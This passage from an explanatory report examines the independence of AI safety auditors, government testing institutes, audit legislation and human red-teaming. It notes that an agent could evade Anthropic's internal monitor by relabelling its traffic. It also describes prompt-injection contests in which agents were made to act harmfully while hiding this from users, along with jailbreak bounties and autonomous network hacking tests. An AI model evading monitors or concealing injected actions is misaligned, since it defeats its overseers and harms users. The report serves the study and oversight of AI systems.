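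Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this problem is especially serious for loss of control. An accountant who approves a company's books applies rules that other accountants know. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and companies seldom make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. The auditor therefore has to rely on judgement, and the field can't develop better standards if the evidence behind that judgement stays private.

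The developers give serious reasons for secrecy. Anthropic says that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. It also defends the redactions in METR's assessment partly on safety grounds, because a rival that learned how Anthropic speeds up its research could speed up too. But a person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an auditor needs to judge a model's risk. Both companies may also be preparing to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations, which would give them a financial reason to interpret secrecy broadly.

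A neutral reader with clearance could help with such disputes by deciding whether each passage really contains a secret. GovAI proposes a more limited arrangement, in which developers have only a narrowly defined right to redact and the auditor keeps editorial control.

### Is this "employee-level" access?

Transluce writes that its access to OpenAI "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of the assessors could read the company's Slack. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

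Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing. The approval rule seems likely to discourage the employees with the most to tell from speaking, particularly so soon after OpenAI dismissed METR's technical contact there.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Ahmad said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. There are also practical reasons to withhold access to Slack. GovAI notes that messaging channels mix safety matters with personal information and business strategy, and that employees might move sensitive discussions elsewhere if they knew an evaluator was reading.

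An auditor who can see only what a company selects may miss weaknesses in its systems. In March 2026, for METR's first embedded assessment, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The monitoring covered only traffic that the company's software labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so an agent could avoid the monitor entirely by changing a single setting to relabel its traffic. METR said that some of the weaknesses it found would have been "highly non-obvious" to someone without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

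Apollo had argued in September that meaningful outside testing needs access equivalent to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published the next day, warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access, resources or influence on decisions. Apollo then accepted a pilot with less access than it had called for. That may be a reasonable first step, since OpenAI was not obliged to let anyone in. But EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), a brief second-hand report from December 4, says Apollo now considers the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. The article quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training".

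Security is a good reason for OpenAI to keep evaluators on company laptops and stop them from copying models. It is a weaker reason to supervise their conversations with employees who already know the secrets, because evaluators sign confidentiality agreements and the company can redact their reports.

### Friends and former colleagues

Few people know how to evaluate the most capable models, and many who do have worked for AI companies, live near them or have friends there. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

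Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, praises METR's candour but answers "No", arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that the company could not revoke. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the company under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic under that rule.

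METR says it takes no funding from frontier AI companies. This removes the most obvious way for a developer to reward it, although METR used free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Credits don't enrich anyone personally, but a large investigation may be impossible without them. Refusing funding also doesn't address evaluators' friendships with a developer's staff, or their hopes of working there one day.

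METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence that its ties to the company don't prevent criticism, but they can't show whether METR would have been harsher without those ties. Social ties may also help auditors, since engineers may explain a problem more freely to someone they know. Credit rating agencies may similarly have learned more from clients who paid them.

Financial interests are easier to regulate. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends barring people from evaluating a company if they or an immediate family member hold shares in it. Former employees often hold shares, because staff at private companies may wait years before they can sell. The paper also recommends that evaluators not sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. The idea comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which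 the United States passed in 2002 after Enron collapsed, and which bars auditors from selling certain other services to their clients. Such a rule would create difficulties for any firm that finds a weakness in a developer's safeguards and then offers to fix it.

### Standards and waiting periods

The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work. Transluce will use it to document the terms of its pilot in its final report. If every auditor did the same, readers could compare agreements without searching through announcements, and auditors could point to the standard when a developer asked for an unusual restriction.

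A standard of this kind works mainly by making bad terms visible. It can't make a developer accept better ones, and Transluce will report under the standard even though it can't publish results on internal-only models. It would be simple to add the disclosures that Bak-Coleman found missing, such as donors' stakes in AI companies, although some donors might object.

OpenAI's rules for its pilots include cooling-off periods, which are waiting times between one job and another. A developer wants these to stop an evaluator from taking its secrets straight to a competitor. The public has more reason to worry that an evaluator will write a gentle report and then join the company it covers, which a period that bars only moves to competitors would not prevent. Long waits can also make it harder for small organisations to hire, because skilled people may refuse a job that keeps them out of most of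 the industry for a year afterwards.

### Paying and choosing from a distance

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading companies pay into a common fund, which would then select and pay the auditors. They suggest a contribution of 0.05% of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI. The largest companies were spending between $19 billion and $100 billion when they wrote in 2025, so each would pay roughly

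0.0005 × $19 billion ≈ $10 million to 0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million.

This is close to what large American companies pay for financial audits. It is also much less than the $200 million a year that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend on their partnership, so money does not seem to be the main obstacle.

Under the proposal, an independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set requirements for auditors, move them to a different company after a fixed period, and give them a protected way to report interference. An auditor could then write a harsh report without losing its fee, since the developer would not be paying it.

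The fund would still depend on the companies as a group. Koivula and Tlaie want the developers' own Frontier Model Forum to set it up and provide the initial money. If the companies thought the auditors had become too strict, they could reduce their contributions together. A fixed formula for contributions and a multi-year contract would make this harder.

Who chooses the auditor may matter as much as who pays, and a fund that pays auditors does not have to choose them. A neutral body could assign auditors at random, as in the Gujarat experiment. It might keep a list of approved auditors, draw one for each assessment and let the developer object only for a stated reason, such as the auditor having recently worked for a competitor.

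Random assignment works best with many interchangeable auditors, as in Gujarat. AI auditors are more specialised. Apollo, for example, concentrates on models that deceive their developers, and SecureBio on biological risks. Drawing at random from two or three specialists would still prevent a developer from always choosing the same one, but it would offer little variety. The neutral body would also have to secure access in advance, because being paid from the fund does not help an auditor who isn't allowed to see the training records.

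### Who checks the auditors?

Readers can't easily tell a careful auditor from a careless one, especially when much of the evidence is secret. The paper on verification organisations proposes that accredited bodies set requirements for evaluators and certify each one. Koivula and Tlaie also want formal accreditation, based on agreed standards for methods and evidence.

Certification can confirm that an evaluator has the right training and no shares in the developer, but it does not show whether a particular report is sound. To judge that, an overseer would have to read some of the unredacted reports and check them against the underlying records. American financial auditing has such an overseer, a board created by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that inspects firms' audits of public companies and can fine the firms or bar them from doing such audits.

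An overseer of AI auditors would need qualified inspectors from the same small group of experts and access to several developers' secrets. It would have to deal with pressure from developers as well as mistakes by auditors. If a company ended an agreement a week after a critical report, someone would need to find out why. Koivula and Tlaie want sanctions for companies that retaliate, but a voluntary body could do little to a developer that left.

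## Do government institutes and legal duties make testing more independent?

A government could require developers to cooperate with evaluators. It can also employ its own testers, who do not need fees or repeat business from the developers they examine.

### What state testers gain and what they still need

The British government founded its AI Security Institute in 2023 to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years or so, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The state pays its staff, so they don't lose a client if they write a harsh report. The institute can also get help that a private auditor can't easily hire. It built its recent hacking tests in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ and knows about real attacks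 that remain secret.

A government institute doesn't need a developer's money to test its models, but it still depends on the developer for access. A road safety agency can crash-test a car bought from a dealer, while an AI institute can buy only the access that the public gets. To test an unreleased model, or one without its safeguards, it needs the developer's cooperation, which in Britain and the United States has depended on voluntary agreements.

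Britain's AI Security Institute answers to politicians, who may want both frank warnings about AI and investment from AI companies. In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security" and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. If its reports don't mention bias, that doesn't mean its staff looked for bias and found none.

### Britain's test of two OpenAI models

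On December 1, 2026, the AI Security Institute published the results of its hardest hacking test so far. The test used a cyber range, a simulated computer network that people or models can attack without hurting anyone. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes this range, called Zero Energy, as a company network whose design had been through a security review. The models had to find and use a way in without human help.

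Many hacking exercises contain a weakness that the designers planted, so a solution exists. Zero Energy had no planted weakness, which makes a success more impressive because the model found something the designers had not put there. Failures are harder to interpret, since until some model succeeded, nobody could be sure that the network was beatable.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Its median run cost $168.

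Twelve runs are enough to show that the result was not luck. If the model's true chance of success were below 78%, it would succeed in all 12 runs less than 5% of the time, since 0.78¹² ≈ 0.05. But all 12 runs were against the same network, so they can't be used to estimate how often the model would succeed against a different one.

Three conditions made the attack easier than a real one would be. To measure raw skill, the institute chose to test the models with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking off and no security team watching the network. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the AI Security Institute warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform with the safeguards on, as in the public product.

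The error weakens the result but does not invalidate it. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, its failures show that the access alone was not enough. But nobody can say how many of the 23 successes the newer models would have managed without it. The institute deserves some credit for disclosing a mistake that made its headline less dramatic, because a state body can also gain from alarming results. Ministers are more likely to fund an institute that finds serious dangers.

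The finding was also relevant to OpenAI's rating of its own models. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, without human help, the model can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one step lower, at "High". When it previewed Astra, OpenAI said the model's early test results were too strong to rule out "Critical".

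The institute concluded that its results supported a "Critical" rating for both Astra models. The results fit the part of the rating's definition about new attacks fairly well, because the network was well protected and had no planted way in. They can't establish the part about many real systems, because the institute used only one simulated network.

The institute, an outsider with no fee at stake, confirmed a rating that was inconvenient for OpenAI. That is useful, but it was an easy test of the institute's independence because OpenAI had already taken the cautious view. A harder test would come if the institute thought a developer's rating was too low. It could publish its disagreement, but it could not change the rating or stop a release, and the developer could refuse it access to the next model.

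The report has been useful outside OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now. But readers can't yet use the range to compare companies, because the institute has reported results only for OpenAI's models. It expects to test other developers' models later.

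### The American centre and the White House

The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, a division of the Commerce Department. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to place three senior CAISSI officials under two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross. Kratsios directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Cairncross is the National Cyber Director. According to the report, the Commerce Secretary had six months earlier invited both men to help manage the centre.

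The Associated Press published a fuller account on November 8, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff, said that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader. One director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

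The White House did not respond to the news agency's specific questions about CAISSI. It instead said in a statement that President Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned his science advisers to report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership.

Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. (A think tank's paper, Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, puts the figure at $15 million and still considers it too small for systematic testing.)

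Both accounts show how little protection the centre has, though neither contains evidence that anyone changed a finding. Some private auditors' contracts let them disclose redactions, but CAISI's staff have no known right to do so. If a White House official asked them to drop a sentence, the public would probably never hear about it, especially now that the centre has stopped publishing. An informal reporting line makes this worse because it leaves few records of who asked for what.

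The British institute gives readers some protection by publishing how many runs it made, which one failed to finish and what went wrong in the setup. But it is part of a government department, and a future minister could tell it to publish less.

### Five sets of rules

A law can give testers a right of access and developers a reason to comply. The main rules in Europe and the United States differ greatly in how far they do this.

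The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk. One way for companies to show compliance is to sign the accompanying voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, must still comply by other means. Signatories agree to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find suitable evaluators. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could impose fines.

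California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on each new frontier model. They must disclose how far outsiders took part in assessing the model, but they don't have to involve any. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, is similar. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of such rules by the think tank CSIS, notes that the New York act requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, unlike most of the other rules, does not protect whistleblowers.

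The FRONTIER Act would go further. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on July 23, 2026, with Lori Trahan among its cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It is still a bill, and Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of the AI bills approved in committee had reached the House floor. Illinois legislators have passed SB 315, which differs from the California and New York laws mainly by requiring independent audits, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*.

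Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord, a set of voluntary pledges, on September 29, 2026. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it. The accord originally had no deadlines, but on December 3 the companies agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by December 31. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. By that same January date, each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

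| Rule | Who faces evaluation | Who may evaluate | Who chooses | What the public sees | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Developers of models with systemic risk | The developer, usually with a qualified outsider | The developer; the Commission can also appoint experts | Summaries of the safety framework and model report | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
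| California, SB 53 | Large developers, which may assess themselves | The developer or anyone it picks | The developer | The framework and a report on each new model | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers, which may assess themselves | The developer or anyone it picks | The developer | The framework, including how it uses outsiders | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
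| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Large developers every year; the largest also at least every six months | An auditor without financial ties; for the largest, also a licensed organisation | The developer | A summary and a redacted report | $1 million per violation per day |
| White House accord | The six signatories | An external auditor | The company | A timetable for safety controls | None |

In every row of the table, the developer picks its own evaluator. Only the European rules also let a public authority choose one. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. This power resembles the arrangement in Gujarat, where plants had to accept the auditor they were assigned, but the Commission can use it only in certain circumstances.

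The penalties are just as uneven. Suppose a developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion refuses for 90 days to give an evaluator records that the evaluator is entitled to. The largest European fine would be 3% of revenue, or $600 million. The FRONTIER Act would allow up to $90 million. California would fine the developer at most $1 million for a single violation, and the accord would impose no fine.

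The accord also sets no deadline for auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. None of the dated commitments covers who qualifies as an auditor or whether the findings will be public. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract on December 31 with a firm that has never tested a language model. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. The pledges may still matter, since a company that has publicly promised an audit will be embarrassed if it doesn't have one.

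### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, would set up two checks. The first applies to developers of frontier models that have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Each would have to hire an auditor every year to assess whether it was following its own safety framework. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would have a right to the records, systems and staff it reasonably needed, though the developer could restrict note-taking and make the auditor read documents on site.

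The second check covers whether the framework is good enough, because a company can fully comply with a weak one. For this check, developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would have to hire an "independent verification organisation" licensed by the Commerce Department. These organisations would also have to cover risks from models that a developer uses only internally.

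Several details would make it harder for a developer to soften bad news. The verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit it first. The report would have to describe any important limits on access. The developer could redact the public version to protect trade secrets, security and a few other things, but it would have to explain each redaction. Officials could ask the Commerce Department to review any redaction that seemed too broad.

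A lenient verifier could also lose its licence. The government would have to revoke it if models the verifier had approved turned out to lack acceptable protection, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. But the bill would protect verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except in cases of wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. A merely careless verifier would therefore risk little beyond its licence, although few organisations might take the work without that protection.

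The standard leaves a lot to judgement. Risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. Two honest verifiers could estimate the chance of disaster at one in a thousand and one in a million, and there is no agreed method for deciding which is right. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so the definition would not cover a model that helped hundreds of stalkers track their former partners.

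The bill would not make testing politically independent either. An under secretary appointed by the Commerce Secretary, in the same department as CAISI, would license the verifiers. An administration that wanted lenient audits could therefore license verifiers it expected to go easy on developers.

### Should governments require audits?

Supporters of mandatory audits argue that the least careful company can stay out of a voluntary system, as it could have stayed out of METR's assessment of four developers. A legal duty also keeps a careful company from losing time to a rival that skips the tests. ARI, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without outside verification, officials will be able to enforce California's law only in fairly egregious cases, because they would usually have to learn about a broken promise from the company itself.

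Schwab's *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* draws a comparison with aviation, where the American regulator let Boeing's employees do more and more of the work of certifying its aircraft, and 346 people died in two crashes of the 737 MAX. Certification was compulsory throughout but failed because Boeing's own employees were doing it, so the example is also a warning about relying on legal mandates alone.

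A serious objection to legal duties is that developers can meet them by box-ticking. Under New York's law, Schwab writes, a developer satisfies its duty equally well with rigorous evaluators or with "cursory tick-box consultants". Penalising companies for breaking their own frameworks can even backfire, because a framework that promises very little carries the least legal risk. Schwab would require assessors not only to check compliance but also to repeat the developer's tests of what a model can do, attack its safeguards, and judge whether the framework is adequate. Judging adequacy is the hardest of these tasks because no authoritative standard exists.

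Cost is a weaker objection for the companies these rules cover. If an audit cost $10 million, three yearly audits would cost 3% of the AI spending of the smallest developer that the FRONTIER Act would require to hire an auditor. For the smallest developer that would also need a licensed verifier, they would cost 0.3%. Smaller companies would struggle to pay this much, which is a good reason to exempt them.

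The shortage of experts is harder to solve with money. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act seem to have expected this shortage. The duty to hire a verifier would begin only a year after the government had licensed one able to take on a client, and Congress would receive a yearly report on how many verifiers exist and how independent they are. If a law created demand for verifiers faster than people could train, consultants who know how to audit but not how to test a model would probably fill the gap.

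Standards also become outdated quickly. In April 2026, a model beat the British institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network for the first time. By December, two models were beating its hardest simulation in every completed run. FAI, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, sees this as a reason to license organisations that can update their methods instead of writing technical standards into law. The bill would have the government review its own requirements for frameworks every year and revoke the licence of a verifier whose methods had become obsolete. But it defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, more than 10²⁶ calculations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the rules wouldn't cover those models until Congress changed the law.

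Even an up-to-date standard depends on tests that work. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise, but warns that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend remain "notoriously difficult" to build. A compulsory audit that uses a poor test could do harm by giving the public official but unfounded reassurance.

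There is also disagreement about who should do the testing. ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) argues that the government should test models and inspect developers itself from the start, possibly adding accredited private verifiers later. Developers could then no longer choose their examiner, but testing would depend much more on an agency like CAISSI. Using private verifiers spreads the risk of political interference across several organizations, but leaves the risk that commercial interests will influence the results. A sensible compromise would be for a public body to assign licensed verifiers to developers, and for the law to protect the reports of both the verifiers and the public body from political editing.

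Many of the advocates have a stake in the answer. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's audit requirement, which would apply to OpenAI itself. A single national standard could spare the company from having to follow different laws in each state. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* welcomes the spread of a licensing model that Fathom spent two years developing. Fathom isn't known to sell audits, but it would gain influence if Congress adopted its idea. Evaluators who call for compulsory outside assessment have a more direct interest, because the law would oblige developers to become their customers.

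## What do human red-teamers find, and what does it mean when they find nothing?

A red-teamer who makes a model misbehave has proved that it can misbehave in that way, but finding nothing is much weaker evidence that the model is safe. The model may resist attacks well, but the tester may also have had too little time, the wrong expertise or little reason to keep trying.

### How an exercise runs

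Anthropic's research paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test of filters meant to stop a model from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The test was a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders for the flaws they report. Of the 800 people who applied, Anthropic invited 405 based on their experience, available time and ethical judgement, and about 183 actively took part.

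The brief contained ten questions that the model should refuse to answer. Participants could win up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which here meant a single method that drew detailed answers to all ten. For two months they attacked one version of the system, Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind a prototype of the filters. Anthropic did not log their hours. It paid them $50 for each completed survey and estimated a total of 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

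When someone reports an attack, a grader decides whether it worked. In a later exercise, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the grader was a language model, which counted an answer as a success if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards. The developer can then use the successful attacks to repair its safeguards, and should ideally have people attack the repaired version too.

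The wording of the brief given to red-teamers can change the result. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, with time limits ranging from thirty minutes to two weeks. They then rewrote five real briefs for human testers into 45 versions and gave each version to the same attacking model, which made 22,500 attacks on five other models. Briefs that named the harm very broadly or very precisely led to more successful attacks than those in between. Briefs with examples of harm also tended to have more successful attacks, while those with explicit definitions of harm tended to have fewer. People may respond differently from the attacking model, but the experiment suggests that a developer could make an exercise find fewer failures just by rewording the brief.

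### What different red-teamers gain

Members of a developer's own red team earn a salary whether or not they find anything, so they have little reason to collect easy finds. But a serious find may delay a launch that their colleagues want. They can test a product early and talk directly to the engineers who will fix it. Microsoft's red team reports in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that it works with colleagues and experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on ways to test for psychological and social harms.

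Contracted experts work on the problem the client sets. OpenAI vets the members of its red-teaming network, decides whom to call on, and may use some for only five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. An expert who hopes to be invited back will probably answer the company's question carefully but has less reason to raise questions the company would not welcome.

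Paid public contests tend to reward quantity and speed. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest with 22 models and a $171,800 prize pool. It rewarded contestants for their total number of breaks, for speed and for being the first to break a model. A contestant who finds an attack that works on one model will naturally try it on the other 21 before looking for a different weakness. The organisers used several leaderboards to encourage variety.

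Bug bounties for jailbreaks usually pay for a single severe finding. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed, harmful biological information, and Anthropic alone decides what qualifies. OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a similar finding to $50,000 in July 2026.

OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks and pays for problems such as attacks that hijack a user's AI agent, provided the hijack works at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). A hijack that works once in a hundred tries would not qualify, although a criminal who used it against 10,000 people would succeed about 100 times.

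Finding flaws in ordinary software can pay more than finding flaws in a model's behaviour. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the top payment is for exceptional security flaws and that clear, reproducible reports earn extra. A researcher who can do both kinds of work may therefore prefer to look for flaws in OpenAI's software.

Both companies' jailbreak bounties require confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's participants can't disclose a jailbreak without permission, even after the company has fixed it. Secrecy keeps effective attacks away from criminals, but it can also keep them from other developers whose models have the same weakness. Models from different companies often share weaknesses. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports attack strategies that worked across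 several companies' models.

Uninvited researchers get no reward from the developer. They may gain a publication or a reputation, so they have more reason to look for new and striking findings than to retest patiently. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that most of this research had concentrated on Meta's and OpenAI's models. OpenAI's models had many users, while researchers could download Meta's and attack them without the risk of losing an account.

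### Crowdworkers in 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a large early exercise at Anthropic. The researchers recruited 324 American crowdworkers, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where they paid $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations. The workers tried to make an AI assistant behave badly on topics of their own choice. At each turn they saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end they rated their success from 0 to 4. They did not know which model they were attacking. The models came in three sizes and four types, from a plain language model to one trained on human feedback.

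The workers made 38,961 attacks and considered about 35% of them successful. Models trained on human feedback became harder to break as they grew larger, while the other types showed no such trend, both judged by an automated measure of harm. The hardest type to break generated 16 replies and kept the least harmful ones, but it tended to avoid harm by being evasive.

Paying workers by the conversation affected what they produced. About 50 of them made roughly 80% of the attacks, and some saved time by reusing the same template with different words. The workers also disagreed about what counted as success. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the attacks again, their agreement with one another and with the original attacker was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

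The exercise also missed some kinds of attack. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that asked for harmful code, even though the models had been trained partly on code. Anthropic's staff, testing informally, found a successful type of attack that was missing from the published collection.

### Bounties and contests since 2025

None of the 183 participants in Anthropic's bounty found a universal jailbreak. In February 2025 the company opened an improved version of the filters to the public for a week and challenged people to get eight questions past them. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The company paid the four a total of $55,000. If the demonstration had ended on the fifth day,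 Anthropic could have truthfully said that hundreds of people had failed to break the system.

The company had announced prizes only on the third day, so the late successes may owe something to money as well as time.

Anthropic later tested a redesigned system for more than 1,700 hours and reports that an estimated 198,000 attempts uncovered one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. The estimate includes only participants whose messages the filters had blocked more than 5% of the time, because others might have joined for reasons other than red-teaming. Counting ordinary use of the model could have made the search look more thorough than it was.

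Agents give attackers more opportunities. Dziemian and colleagues ran a contest on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. An attack succeeded if it made the agent do something harmful and kept any sign of it out of the agent's reply to the user. The contest had a $40,000 prize pool and attracted 464 people, who made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes kept rising in step with attempts until the end, so the contestants had probably not run out of attacks.

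The difficulty of the tasks also affects a contest's results. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) studied a ten-day contest with 217 active players. About 98% of them completed the introductory task, but only about 34% completed the final one. The organisers could have described the same players as almost always successful or usually unsuccessful, depending on which task they quoted.

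### People with and without automation

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compared manual and automated attacks on the same systems. It analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges from a public training site run by the security company Dreadnode. Users could type messages by hand or send them with a program. The researchers used behavioural rules, a trained classifier and language models to tell the two apart.

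People who worked entirely by hand solved 47.6% of the challenges they attempted, while those who used some automation solved 69.5%. Among the second group, people who relied only on automation solved 76.9%, and those who combined it with manual work solved 63.1%. But on some creative challenges, successful manual attackers were about five times faster.

The researchers did not assign anyone to a method, so the difference doesn't show how much automation would help a typical tester. People who can write an attack program may also be more skilled or more persistent. Any session with more than 1,000 requests counted as automated, which makes persistence especially hard to separate from automation.

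### Who is looking?

Of the 324 crowdworkers in the 2022 exercise, 115 completed a demographic survey. None of the respondents was under 25, and only one identified as Hispanic, Latino or Spanish. Such a group could easily miss an insult that relies on teenage slang or a stereotype familiar mainly to its targets.

Background also affects whether people recognise harm. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) cites earlier research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. But people who are better at recognising a harm may not be better at provoking it. *STAR* (2024) describes a way to test this. Members of the relevant group made half of the attacks about that group, and outsiders made the other half.

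Most testing is still in English, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). When Microsoft's team tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other languages, even though the later stage of training had used only English. But all four languages are widely written, and Longpre and colleagues report that outside researchers have found weaknesses in languages with little training data. Translating an English test may also miss harms that depend on local politics or culture. A challenge in Singapore, described in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), addressed this by testing for bias across nine countries and languages.

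Testers also need different expertise now. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking chatbots. Attacks on agents require more technical skill, and the company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said that fewer people are now both able and willing to do the work. If technical specialists come to dominate red-teaming contests, testers will probably find more hijacked agents and fewer instances of bad legal or medical advice.

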